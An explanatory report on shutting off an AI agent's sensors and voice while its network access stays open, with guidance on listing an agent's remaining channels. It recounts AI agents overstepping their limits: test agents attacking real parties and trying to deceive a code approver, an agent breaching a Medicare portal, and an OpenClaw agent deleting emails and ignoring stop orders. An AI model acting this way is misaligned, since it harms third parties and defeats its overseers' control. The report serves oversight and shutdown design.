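# Partial shutdown of an AI agent: cutting its sensors and voice while it keeps network access

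## What a partial shutdown turns off and what it leaves running

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model repeatedly takes in information, chooses an action and carries it out through tools. Some agents also have hardware in a room, such as a camera, microphone, speaker or wheels. Partial shutdown here means cutting an agent's sensors and voice while leaving its processing and network connection on. Full shutdown requires that no instance of the agent is running, that none can restart without authorisation, and that none of the agent's access rights still work.

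An agent that loses its sensors and voice can keep working as long as it can compute, reach a network and use its credentials (the passwords, keys or tokens that let it into a service). The remaining risk depends on its unfinished work, the accounts it can use, the destinations it can reach, and who can still watch it and stop it. An agent with no unfinished work and no accounts is close to harmless in this state, but one halfway through a series of payments can complete them if it still has the rights to do so.

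### The agent loop and its four parts

Andon Labs, a company that also runs AI-operated vending machines, built something close to an office robot under the control of a language model. Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (2025), in *Butter-Bench*, put several large language models in charge of a small wheeled robot and asked them to find and deliver butter. The models could drive, turn, dock, take photographs, look at a map, and read and send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. They were not very good at it (the best completed 40% of the tasks, against 95% for people steering the same robot), but the way the system worked is typical of agents in general. One turn of the loop goes roughly like this:

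1. The software around the model, which engineers call the harness, collects whatever is new: a photograph, a message, the result of the last action.
2. The harness passes this to the model, along with the record of the task so far.
3. The model runs and produces its next output. Engineers call this step inference. The output names a tool and how to use it, for instance "drive forward 0.2 metres".
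4. The harness carries out the action, adds the result to the record, and starts again.

In one run, GPT-5 photographed three packages, drove its robot 0.2 metres closer, saved a picture with a description, and replied over Slack that the butter was probably in the paper grocery bag with a sticker about chilling perishables. Muting a speaker on the robot would have left Slack, its main way of talking to people, working.

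The agent's loop can run without a camera. A new email, a list of files or the error message from a disabled microphone is text that the harness can give the model, and any of these is enough for another turn. The harness also determines what the agent can do, since it connects the model to files, accounts and software. Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* concludes that an order to stop is of little use if the agent can keep using its tools.

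For someone deciding what to switch off, it helps to separate four parts:

| Part | What it does | Typical hardware or software | After a partial shutdown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perception | Brings information about the room to the model | Camera, microphone | Off |
| Output | Produces effects in the room | Speaker, wheels | Speaker off; wheels need a separate decision |
| Processing | Runs the model and the harness | A computer in the device or a server elsewhere | On |
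| Connectivity | Links the processing to accounts and other machines | Wi-Fi, a data-centre network | On |

The division between what is turned off and what keeps running is less clear in a real machine than in a table. A channel is any path by which information reaches the agent or its actions reach the world, and a network connection is a channel in both directions. An agent that reads a mailbox is still perceiving, and one that sends a message is still producing output, even with its camera and speaker off. Partial shutdown therefore closes only the channels that pass through the room, leaving the network ones open.

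Even a robot's sensors are easy to shut off incompletely. The Butter-Bench robot has a stereo camera, but it also has a laser scanner for mapping, motion sensors and proximity sensors. Taping over the camera would have left the robot with a usable map of the building.

### Where the model runs

The Butter-Bench robot carries a Raspberry Pi 4B, a computer about the size of a bank card. Three of the tested models, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are far too large to run on that board, and their makers offer them over the internet. So these models almost certainly ran in a data centre while the robot searched for butter.

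Some robots use a model small enough to fit on a computer inside the robot. If the model runs there, the robot's power button stops it too. Sharrock and colleagues note, for example, that the robotics company Figure uses a model of only 7 billion parameters for the planning layer of its Helix system, partly because a smaller model responds faster.

A person standing next to the machine usually cannot tell which kind it is. The device, the computer that runs the harness, and the computer that runs the model may be in three separate places. TechRadar's *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*, an opinion piece by an executive at the software company ThoughtSpot, makes a similar point about where companies keep their data, noting that an application in a Frankfurt data centre may still call a model in another country and depend on login and monitoring services in several more.

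The effect of an off switch also depends on where the harness runs. If it runs on a remote server, pulling the robot's battery disables the body, but the loop continues and receives an error message instead of photographs. If the harness runs on the robot and only the model is remote, pulling the battery stops the loop, but the agent's credentials remain valid and any programs it has started on other machines keep running.

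### An office robot after the cut

In an invented example, a company keeps a wheeled robot in its office, with a camera, a microphone and a speaker. It greets visitors, carries small items and answers spoken questions. The model and the harness run on a server that the company rents from a hosting provider. The agent has a mail account, and a cloud account where it can store files and start programs. It has also started three sub-agents to do parts of its work. One answers routine mail, another orders office supplies, and the third keeps the shared files in order.

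An employee complains about the camera. A technician disconnects the camera, the microphone and the speaker, parks the robot in a corner and switches off its motors.

The model still runs on the rented server. The harness still checks the mailbox, and a message there starts a new turn just as a spoken request would have. The agent can still send mail, change files and start programs in the cloud account. The three sub-agents never used the camera or the speaker, so the technician's work doesn't affect them. If the agent approved an order for supplies a minute before the cut, the order goes through. Everyone in the office sees a dark, silent robot, and most will reasonably assume that it is off.

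The technician was right to deal with the motors separately. During the Butter-Bench tests, models often failed to tell stairs from ramps even with a working camera. One model drove closer to some stairs to photograph them as a warning to staff, but it steered badly and took the robot over the edge. A robot that can still drive after losing its camera is a physical hazard, whatever it does on the network.

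### Why anyone would stop there

Privacy is the most obvious reason to cut an agent's sensors and leave the rest running. Sharrock and colleagues tested how their robot would treat private information under pressure. They ran its battery low, led the model to believe that the charger was broken, and offered to fix it in exchange for a picture of an open laptop at an empty desk. The screen showed a document, clearly marked as confidential, about staff the company was letting go. Claude Opus 4.1 sent the picture. The researchers acknowledge that it may not have understood what it was looking at; its message described the screen as an email inbox.

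Disconnecting the camera beforehand would have prevented that photograph. However, the robot could still have sent a photograph it had already saved, because it sent the picture over Slack, which would still have worked. A partial shutdown therefore protects privacy only by preventing new recordings.

An office may also want to end a disturbing interaction, such as a robot that keeps talking to a distressed visitor or a visitor who keeps shouting instructions at the robot. Cutting the speaker and the microphone ends either interaction, and anyone present can hear that the speaker, at least, has gone quiet. A partial shutdown probably comes closest to being sufficient in this case, provided that nothing the visitor said has already started work elsewhere.

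One reason to leave the processing on is to preserve evidence. After an incident, investigators want to know what the agent did and what it was about to do, and some of that information may exist only in the running program's memory. Ariel Parnes of the cybersecurity company Mitiga, quoted in Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, thinks stopping an agent is easier than knowing in time which one to stop and then proving what it did. But an agent that keeps running can also send more mail and overwrite files, so leaving it on protects the evidence only if the agent cannot alter that evidence.

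The other reason to leave network access on is to keep a service running, and in a business this may be the most common reason. ETN's *Tekoälyagentin tappokytkin on vasta viimeinen keino*, a Finnish article whose title calls the kill switch a last resort, reports the security company Check Point's argument that stopping an agent also stops its useful work, and may leave a software migration, a customer's request or a report half done. Check Point also warns that users will look for ways around safety mechanisms that interrupt them too readily. It prefers software that compares each planned action with the agent's original task, blocks the dangerous ones and offers a safe alternative. Check Point has a commercial interest in this argument, but the disruption it describes is real. In the office-robot case, customers may depend on the sub-agent that answers mail, and a complaint about a camera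 is a poor reason to cut them off.

The AI safety literature describes the opposite design, an "oracle" that only answers questions and has no network access.

### The off switch from 1951 to 2026

The idea that people could control intelligent machines by switching them off goes back to the first years of electronic computing. Turing (1951) raised it in *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a radio talk broadcast on the BBC Third Programme on 15 May 1951, according to the archive entry for the typescript. He said that if machines came to think more intelligently than people, then even if we kept them subservient, perhaps by "turning off the power at strategic moments", we would feel greatly humbled as a species.

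Turing's remark about the off switch was about human pride. He assumed for the sake of argument that the switch would work, and did not examine whether it would. Another passage in the same talk bears on partial shutdown. Turing imagined testing a machine with typewritten questions and answers, so that its imitation of a human voice would not matter, since he considered the voice irrelevant to whether the machine could think.

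Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that an off switch works only if the operator also knows when to use it. He compared the problem to locomotor ataxia, a condition in which patients may have sound muscles and motor nerves but cannot stand because they can no longer sense the position of their body. If a machine processes incoming data faster than people can follow, he wrote, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off".

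Wiener worried mainly about speed, but one of his examples unfolds slowly. The owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum output and goes bankrupt on unsold bottles. The factory's switch worked, but he learned too late that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener returned to the subject in the 1961 edition of *Cybernetics*, in a passage reproduced in Goodreads' *Cybernetics Quotes*. He had often heard that learning machines pose no new danger because people can turn them off at will. He replied that to turn a machine off effectively, people need to know whether the danger point has arrived.

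Wiener's point applies fairly well to the office robot. Its employer can stop the rented server at any time, but the silent robot in the corner gives nobody a reason to do so.

By 2026 the argument had moved from lectures to products and legislation. A kill switch, as the term is now used, lets an authorised person or system stop an agent quickly. Interest in it rose sharply after July, when OpenAI's agents escaped the limits of a security test and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Lawmakers in Washington had by then proposed making such switches compulsory. Hall (2026), in *What even is an AI kill switch?*, asked several specialists why companies do not simply build one. Mark Nitzberg of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley contrasted AI with a factory, where one big switch stops every machine. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, thought the difficulty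 depends on scale. A company that controls the servers can cut their power or network connection, and locally "you literally unplug a cable". He called doing the same across the world almost impossible.

Other accounts are more pessimistic. The Indian Express (2026) reports that most experts consider kill switches impractical, because AI systems run across many data centres with backup equipment designed to keep them online. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* also finds no single off switch. Vermeer's distinction seems to explain much of this disagreement. The pessimists have in mind a large model that its developer serves from many sites, whereas an agent on one rented server is far easier to shut down. Even so, the office robot has a server, two accounts and three sub-agents, so a technician who wants to stop everything has to deal with all of them.

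Between them, two commercial products of 2026 are designed to stop the running program, prevent its restart, and cut off its network access and credentials, all of which a partial shutdown leaves in place. Axios describes a tool from MuleSoft, a subsidiary of the software company Salesforce, that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and then blocks the credentials the agent needs. The security company CrowdStrike sells a switch that, according to Cybernews, terminates an agent where it runs, prevents it from launching again and cuts off its access to the company network. These are the vendors' own descriptions, and they don't establish how well the tools work against a capable agent.

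## Listing what the agent can still learn and do over the network

After the technician in the office-robot example has silenced the machine, someone has to work out which channels are still open. One method is to take each function that the cut seems to have removed and check whether the network offers a substitute. This is more reliable than starting from the agent's job description, which misses a lot. For example, a mail account that the company set up for customer questions can carry any other message.

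### What a network can replace

An agent without a camera can still read web pages, mail and files, and it may even be able to see the room. Many offices have security cameras and video-meeting equipment on the same network, and the agent can view pictures from any of them for which it has a working login. Calendars and door-entry records also show who is in the building. After a privacy complaint, these sources are the part of the inventory to check first, because the employee who objected to the robot's camera has gained little if the agent can open recordings of the corridor.

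An agent whose speaker has been cut off can still send emails, chat messages and public posts, which reach people far beyond the room. People in the room can see where a speaker's voice comes from, but a stranger who receives an email may have no idea that a program wrote it.

An agent can also act over the network without a physical arm that someone could disconnect. It can make payments, place orders, change code, and operate any machine that accepts commands over a network, such as a door lock or a heating system. Companies now sell agents that do this kind of work as ordinary products. In November 2026, OpenAI's *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare* introduced "computer-use agents" for work across healthcare systems, which operate existing software much as a clerk would.

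The agent's ability to store notes over the network is easier to overlook. The model keeps nothing from one turn to the next, so deleting the harness's record of the task makes the agent lose track of its work unless it has saved notes elsewhere. It could save them in a file store, a mailbox, or a web page that anyone can edit. CTech reports that OpenAI has acknowledged its agents used wiki sites as improvised message boards, which let them both communicate and store notes.

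With a cloud account, the agent can also run in a second place, and any program it starts there keeps running when the first server stops.

For the office robot, the inventory looks like this:

| Function | What the network offers instead | What the office robot still has | Where to check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensor | Web pages, mail, files, other cameras | Its mailbox and the shared files, including any security-camera recordings stored there | Mailbox settings, folder permissions |
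| Voice | Mail, chat, posts | Its mail account and the sub-agent that answers routine mail | The mail provider's log of sent messages |
| Hand | Payments, orders, code changes, connected machines | Supply orders, changes to shared files, programs in the cloud account | The suppliers' order histories, the cloud provider's activity log |
| Memory | File stores, mailboxes, public pages | Cloud storage, shared files, unsent drafts | File histories, the drafts folder |
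| Place to run | Rented servers, cloud accounts | The rented server, the cloud account, and wherever the three sub-agents run | The hosting and cloud providers' lists of running programs |

The last column points to records that other companies or systems keep, because the agent may be able to alter its own records. The entries should also cover everything the agent's credentials allow, including things it has never done. If the supplies account can order laptops, the list should include laptops, even if the sub-agent has only bought paper.

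### Bandwidth and influence

These channels can be compared by how much information they carry. *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency* (Coupé, Oh and colleagues, 2019) found that speakers of 17 languages all convey information at a similar rate, about 39 bits a second. A bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely possibilities. *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates*, a summary from CNRS, the French national research centre, explains that the languages range from 5 to 8 bits per syllable, but those with more bits per syllable are spoken more slowly, so the rate stays nearly the same. At 39 bits a second, a language with 5 bits per syllable needs almost 8 syllables a second, and one with 8 bits needs about 5.

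A 100-megabit connection, which is unremarkable for an office, carries up to 100 million bits a second:

100,000,000 ÷ 39 ≈ 2,600,000

By this measure, the connection carries about 2.6 million times as much per second as a voice. It could carry the content of a year of nonstop speech in about 12 seconds.

The ratio exaggerates the difference somewhat. The 39 bits measure only the linguistic content of speech, while the capacity of a connection includes every bit that passes through it. A standard digital telephone call uses 64,000 bits a second for the same speech, and at that rate the office connection carries only about 1,600 voices. The model also can't fill the connection with its own writing. If it produces 100 words a second, at six characters a word and eight bits a character, it uses 4,800 bits a second, or roughly 1/20,000 of the connection's capacity.

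Bandwidth limits some kinds of harm. Copying 100 gigabytes of customer records over this connection would take at least 8,000 seconds, a little over two hours, and a slower connection would give the operators more time to notice the theft.

Bandwidth is a poor measure of the agent's influence. A request to pay a supplier might take 500 characters, or 4,000 bits. The office connection carries that in 40 millionths of a second, and an old dial-up modem would take less than a tenth of a second. The payment depends on whether the bank accepts the credential sent with the request, so slowing the connection to a thousandth of its speed would not reduce the agent's spending power.

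For that reason, the inventory should record the most harm a single message through each channel could do. For the supplies account, this is spending up to the limit. For the cloud account, it is whatever the agent could delete or start with one command, which may be much worse.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, an order router called SMARS at Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, showed how much damage short messages can do. SMARS had no camera, voice or AI model. It received customers' orders for shares, split them into smaller orders and sent those to the trading venues.

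The US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), traced the failure to a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted (*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, 2013). In 2005 Knight moved the counter that the function used to detect when an order was complete, but did not retest the function. In late July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused a setting once used to switch on the old function. A technician missed one of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

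When the market opened, seven servers handled their orders correctly. The eighth applied the setting's old meaning and started sending orders, and without the counter it didn't stop. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but the router never received this update and kept acting on old information. From 212 customer orders, SMARS generated millions of orders and more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. After about 45 minutes, Knight had net purchases of around $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and net short sales (sales of shares it did not own) of around $3.15 billion in 74 others. It lost over $460 million on these positions.

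Before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that each named the disused function, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. After the opening, senior employees saw a very large position building up in one account, but they could not quickly tell where it came from because the account collected trades from several sources.

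They then tried to repair the software while it was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This made things worse, because new orders triggered the old function on those servers as well.

The SEC found that Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it behaved abnormally, and that its technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Disconnecting SMARS would have stopped the orders without anyone having to understand the fault, although Knight would still have held the positions it had already built up. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges, without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013).

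The missed server is probably the most useful detail for anyone making an inventory. Knight's employees chose their repair believing that all eight servers were running the same code, when one was different. Someone who believes an agent has two sub-agents when it has three can make the same kind of mistake.

### AI agents with internet access

SMARS followed fixed rules, so it is weak evidence of what an AI model might do with an open connection. Two incidents in the summer of 2026 provide more direct evidence.

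In the first, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave agents a cybersecurity challenge on simulated networks. It ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in 10 of those runs went beyond the test and took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in their combined 44 runs.

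In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and to deceive the person who had to approve it, but that person refused. AISI found no real-world harm, but it judged that in several cases the agents came close to succeeding, and that stopping them depended on people staying alert. The activity began on 25 July and ended on 28 July, when staff terminated all the runs within an hour of an alert from AISI's security monitoring.

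In this incident, AISI had opened the internet connection so that agents could download tools, but an agent also used it to contact strangers. An operator who lists web access as "reading only" may therefore overlook the agent's ability to send messages. Any inventory should also include the information an agent can leave online for use after its run ends. One agent left public messages explaining how to reuse its accounts and files, and later agents found them and did so.

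AISI warns against reading too much into the episode. It had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. OpenAI likewise describes the conditions as unlike ordinary deployment. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the permitted scope, though agents also overstepped in runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI can't yet say how far the agent believed it was in a fictional test. The runs also weren't independent, because most of the actions came from one sustained line of activity and later agents built on what earlier ones had left behind. Ten runs out of 122 is about 8%, but I would not use that figure to estimate how often agents misbehave elsewhere.

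The problem seems to persist in newer models. On 28 September, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out similar unsanctioned attacks more often than the company's previous models, this time entirely in simulation.

The other incident involved a government system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. On 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to obtain non-public data from one Australian agency. It then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public data.

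The direct damage appears to have been small. OpenAI told the Australian authorities it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, deleted data or kept lasting access. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying the evidence so far showed no broader compromise of the network. He still called the situation unacceptable. The consequences for OpenAI included a government task force and a public apology at a parliamentary inquiry.

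No one noticed the breach for a long time. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, after reviewing old runs, and emailed the responsible agency on 10 September, 83 days after the event. The agency did not read the email for about a day and a half. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed that the breach might never have become known without that email.

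The agent did not need a private account or password to get in. An agent can therefore reach more than a list of its credentials shows, so the inventory needs a separate entry for open internet access, even if the agent has no accounts.

The two incidents and Knight's show that a program can cause harm without physical sensors. Nobody had cut these systems off from a room in the middle of a task, so the incidents don't show whether an agent would carry on after a partial shutdown.

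Incidents this serious also look rare relative to the number of runs. OpenAI's review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and by early October the company had notified a little over 100 organisations. That number is probably incomplete, since the review was still going on, and no US law requires OpenAI to disclose such incidents (Fortune, 2026). An ordinary office agent seems more likely to cause a problem like Knight's, where software keeps doing a job it should have stopped.

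### When a connected agent is inert

Some people would say that the office robot stopped being a concern when people could no longer talk to it, because a model without users does nothing. A trained model is a large file of numbers, and the computer that stores it does nothing with them until a program requests an output. A chatbot that receives no messages therefore stays idle, however capable it is and however fast its network connection.

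This is right about models, but an agent's harness can start a turn without a person, such as when an automatic delivery notice arrives. The Medicare breach is a fairly direct counterexample, because the agent had a task and a connection but no customer was using it. OpenAI said the breach happened during the evaluation of an unreleased model, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

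The inert view does hold for an agent that meets four conditions:

- It has no pending task. This includes work it has given to sub-agents and any instructions it has left where another agent might find them.
- It has no timer, and nothing else that could start a turn, such as a mailbox that the harness checks.
- It has no tools, so the harness cannot turn the model's output into an action.
- It has no usable credentials. Some expire by themselves, but until they do they still count as usable.

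An agent can be harmless at a given moment without meeting all four conditions. If nothing can start a turn, its tools go unused. If it has no tools or credentials, it can work through a pending task without changing anything outside its own server. A supporter of the inert view could reasonably say that requiring all four is excessive.

It makes sense to ask for all of them because any one can change without anyone noticing. Nothing called Knight's old function for nine years, but it was still installed on a server with a live connection to the stock market, and reusing a single setting was enough to reactivate it. If Knight had deleted the function, reusing the setting could not have triggered it.

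Many connected systems meet all four conditions. One example is a research model that has finished its experiment and remains on a test server with no mailbox, tools or accounts. Leaving it on wastes electricity but probably does no other harm unless someone gives it new work and new access.

### A short test

Someone who has to decide quickly whether a partly shut-down agent is still a concern can ask four questions, counting "don't know" as a yes:

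1. Can anything start another turn, such as an unfinished task, a timer or an incoming message?
2. Could the agent then change anything outside its own server, through its tools, its credentials or open internet access?
3. Is anything that it started earlier still running or still due, such as a sub-agent, a program or an order?
4. Could it do serious damage before someone noticed and stopped it?

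If the answers are all no, the agent can stay on. If it can both start a turn and act on the outside world, it remains a concern, and how quickly to act depends on how much damage it could do. Sub-agents and open orders need attention even when the main agent is idle, because they can go ahead without it.

For the office robot, the answer to all four questions is yes. The first three are yes because it has a mailbox, a cloud account, sub-agents and an open supply order. The fourth is yes because nobody is watching the cloud account, where one command could delete files the company needs. If the company had instead bought a robot that only answered visitors' questions aloud, with no mailbox, accounts or sub-agents, disconnecting its camera, microphone and speaker would have left almost nothing to worry about.

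## How losing sensors and voice changes the agent's behaviour and the operator's view

A robot that only answers spoken questions goes idle once a technician disconnects its microphone, because only speech can start its next turn. The office robot keeps working because an email can also start a turn. An agent's behaviour without its sensors depends first on what starts its turns, and then on how its software handles the missing readings. The people responsible for the agent may also lose their usual ways of monitoring and stopping it.

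### Agents that wait, loop or run on a timer

An agent that acts only on microphone input goes idle when the microphone is cut. It stays idle until someone reconnects the microphone or gives it another source of input, but it keeps its instructions and credentials.

An agent working towards a goal in a loop doesn't need new requests to continue, because the result of each action starts the next turn. The loop ends when the model marks the task as finished or the harness reaches a limit. For example, an agent sorting 3,000 files would keep working at the same speed after losing its camera.

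An agent on a timer can look idle but still be due to start work the next morning. Many agents combine a timer with other triggers. One example is OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and instruct through messaging apps. Its *Command queue* documentation describes one queue for incoming messages and "heartbeats" (turns that the software starts at regular intervals), and others for scheduled jobs and sub-agents. If a user stops sending messages, the other triggers remain in place.

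A scheduled task can also outlast an interruption. Willison (2026), in *11 posts tagged "openclaw"*, quotes a notice from Anthropic saying that Cowork, its agent for general computer work, skips a task if the computer is asleep when the task is due, then runs it when the computer wakes. Someone who closes the laptop on Friday and sees nothing happen all weekend may only have postponed the task until reopening it on Monday.

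An operator who watches the agent's accounts as well as its body for ten minutes will usually notice a loop. Watching will not show whether the agent is simply waiting or has a timer set for tomorrow, so the operator also has to read its schedule.

### How software treats a missing reading

If the harness tries to take a photograph after the camera is gone, the result depends on how the developers wrote the software, whether or not they planned for this case.

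The safest choice is usually to treat a missing reading as an error that triggers a fixed procedure. Drone operators plan for the loss of the radio link in this way. A US Air Force document describes the procedure for the Shadow, a small military drone. After 15 seconds without a link, the drone flies directly to a holding point and circles there. If the link has not returned after an hour, a termination system stops the engine and releases a parachute without anyone sending a command.

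Other software treats a missing reading as "no change" and keeps using the last value. This is often sensible for short gaps, because a room's temperature has probably changed little after one missed reading, and a heating system that shut down at every gap would be useless. But when a gap lasts, the software can't tell an old value from a new one unless it stores the time with each value. Knight Capital's router failed in much this way, sending orders because it never received the update that they were complete. A similar fault occurs when software treats an empty result as proof that nothing is there. A camera facing an empty room and a disconnected camera may both produce an empty list of people.

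An agent built on a language model may also look for the information elsewhere. If its task is to tell staff when a visitor arrives and the camera fails, it could reasonably open the door-entry records or another camera on the network, without ill intent, because the task still needs the information. This is the worst of these outcomes for an operator who cut the camera to protect people's privacy. Telling the agent that the camera is off on purpose may help, but blocking its access to the other cameras is more reliable.

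Parts of the same robot can respond differently at the same time when it loses a sensor. The wheel controller may keep the wheels turning at their last speed while the harness records an error and the model searches for another camera. An operator who has tested only one of these components can't predict what the whole robot will do.

### Acting on old information

A robot without a camera or laser scanner can still estimate where it is. It takes its last known position and adds the distance it has travelled since, which it calculates from its speed and the time. Navigators call this dead reckoning. Any error in the speed also accumulates over time:

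position error = speed error × time since the last good position

If the speed estimate is wrong by 5 centimetres a second, then after a minute:

0.05 m/s × 60 s = 3 m

After 20 seconds the error reaches 1 metre, which is wider than many doorways, and after ten minutes it reaches 30 metres. In an office, an error of 3 metres can be enough to confuse a corridor with a staircase.

The calculation assumes a constant error, as there might be if one wheel always slips a little. If the error varies at random from second to second, with a typical size of 5 centimetres a second, much of it cancels out, and the typical position error after a minute is 0.05 × √60, or about 0.4 metres. Errors in direction add to both figures. A robot that drives 30 metres on a heading that is wrong by 5 degrees ends up about 2.6 metres to one side.

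One clear view of a known landmark would correct the robot's estimate of its position, but the robot can't get one after its sensors are cut. Stopping the wheels keeps the robot in place, although a faulty speed sensor could still report movement and cause the software to store a false position. Anyone who restarts the robot should let it find its position again before it drives.

The same reasoning applies to an agent that works with business records. Suppose a shop's database shows 200 kettles at nine in the morning and then stops updating, while the shop keeps selling 12 an hour. By two in the afternoon, the record is 60 too high. If the agent then accepts an order for 180 kettles, it has promised 40 that the shop doesn't have.

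Bank balances are harder because they change in jumps. An account may hold €10,000 at nine o'clock and €2,000 five minutes later, after the company pays its staff. A rule that data must be less than an hour old would work fairly well for the kettles but would not prevent an overdraft. The agent needs to read the balance immediately before it pays, and the bank needs to refuse a payment that the account can't cover.

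An agent that acts on outdated records can make them even less accurate. Suppose the supplies sub-agent, which never used the camera in the original office example, instead relied on the robot to count the packs of paper in a cupboard. It orders ten packs every morning when the count is below five, and the last count before the cut was two. After five working days it has ordered 50 packs, and its record still shows two. Each order looks correct based only on the data the sub-agent had. If the software had treated the missing count as an error, the orders would have stopped on the first morning.

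### The Cruise collision and the choice of a safe action

Engineers often design machines with a safe state, in which the stopped machine and whatever it was operating cause no further harm. A machine may have to move to reach that state, and it needs information about its surroundings to do so.

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which braked hard and steered right but still hit her. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software was designed to either keep the car in place after a collision or pull it over out of traffic, depending on factors such as the point of impact and the apparent severity. It wrongly classified this collision as a side impact and directed the car to pull over while the woman was underneath it.

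General Motors commissioned the engineering consultancy Exponent to investigate. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that Exponent found the woman had dropped out of view of the car's lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. The car had also misjudged its own position. It was already in the lane next to the kerb, so there was much less reason to pull over than its software had calculated. It dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at 7.7 miles an hour. That takes less than two seconds, and even allowing for the time the car took to pick up speed, a person watching remotely would have had almost no time to intervene. She survived with severe injuries.

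Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles of driving. It recalled the software on 950 driverless systems and wrote an update that it said would have kept the car still in this situation.

This case shows the danger of a safety manoeuvre that relies on faulty perception, but it doesn't test a partial shutdown, because nobody had disconnected the car's sensors. A machine with no sensors has even less basis for choosing between manoeuvres, and for a slow indoor robot the better default is almost certainly to stop where it is. Stopping can also create a new danger, such as when a robot stops in a fire exit or a car stops on a railway crossing.

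According to Fortune (2024), Cruise at first told some regulators only that the car had stopped after hitting the woman, and left out that it had then moved again and dragged her. Anyone who receives a report that an agent has stopped should ask what it did in the following minutes.

### What the operator can no longer see or say

Before the cut, the people around an office robot know a good deal about what it is doing without opening a log. It announces that it has ordered paper, its wheels turn, and its camera follows a visitor. After the cut, a busy agent and an idle one look the same from across the room. The operator can still consult the hosting provider's list of running programs or the mail provider's record of sent messages, but only if someone thinks to look. (An agent that nobody can observe well may also have less reason to accept being stopped, which is a separate problem.)

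The operator may also lose a means of control. Agora sells software for live audio and video, and its *Interrupt the agent mid-response* describes two ways for developers to interrupt a voice agent. In the first, the software stops the agent's reply when it detects that a user has started to speak. In the second, the developer's app sends an interrupt command over the network, typically when someone taps a button.

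After a technician disconnects the microphone, people can no longer interrupt the robot by voice. They can still interrupt it with a network command, but this requires the agent's identification number and the right credentials, so a receptionist standing next to the robot probably can't interrupt it at all. If the technician cuts only the speaker, the receptionist can still interrupt the robot by voice but can't hear whether it worked.

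Both of Agora's methods, including the network command, end the current reply so that a new round of conversation can begin, while the agent keeps running. This suits conversation, since a user who talks over the agent usually wants to correct it. But an operator who has tested the "interrupt" button and seen the agent fall silent may wrongly think that the button shuts the agent down.

### The OpenClaw inbox

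In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, found that typing to an agent can also fail to stop it. She was running OpenClaw on a Mac mini and had asked it to suggest emails to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she approved. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but on her real inbox the agent began deleting emails without her approval.

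Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's post and describes her screenshots of the chat. At 6:00 pm Yue asked the agent what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she told it not to do that, then to stop and not do anything, and finally, in capitals, to stop. The agent carried on, and one of its commands included the note "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Yue could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the Mac mini. The Hindustan Times article *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* quotes her telling the agent afterwards that it stopped only when she "killed all the processes on the host".

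Yue blamed the lost instruction on compaction, in which the harness replaces the older parts of a long session with a summary because the model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* explains that her large inbox filled this limited space and that the summary did not reliably preserve her order to wait. This resembles the missing readings described earlier, except that the agent lost a restriction and continued with the main task as though Yue had never set one.

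The agent gave a different explanation. When Yue asked whether it remembered her instruction, it replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." This is weak evidence against her account, because her question had just put the instruction back into the conversation, and a model can produce a confession whether or not it is true.

Different wording might have stopped the run. PC Gamer's *Meta AI safety director watched OpenClaw AI 'speedrun' deleting her inbox* (2026) quotes a reply on X claiming that the word "stop" on its own makes OpenClaw abort. Yue had tried several variations, but not the word by itself. OpenClaw's release notes (2026) show that version 2026.2.24, numbered for the day after her post, added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the phrases that abort a run. The current list in OpenClaw's *FAQ* covers all three orders she typed.

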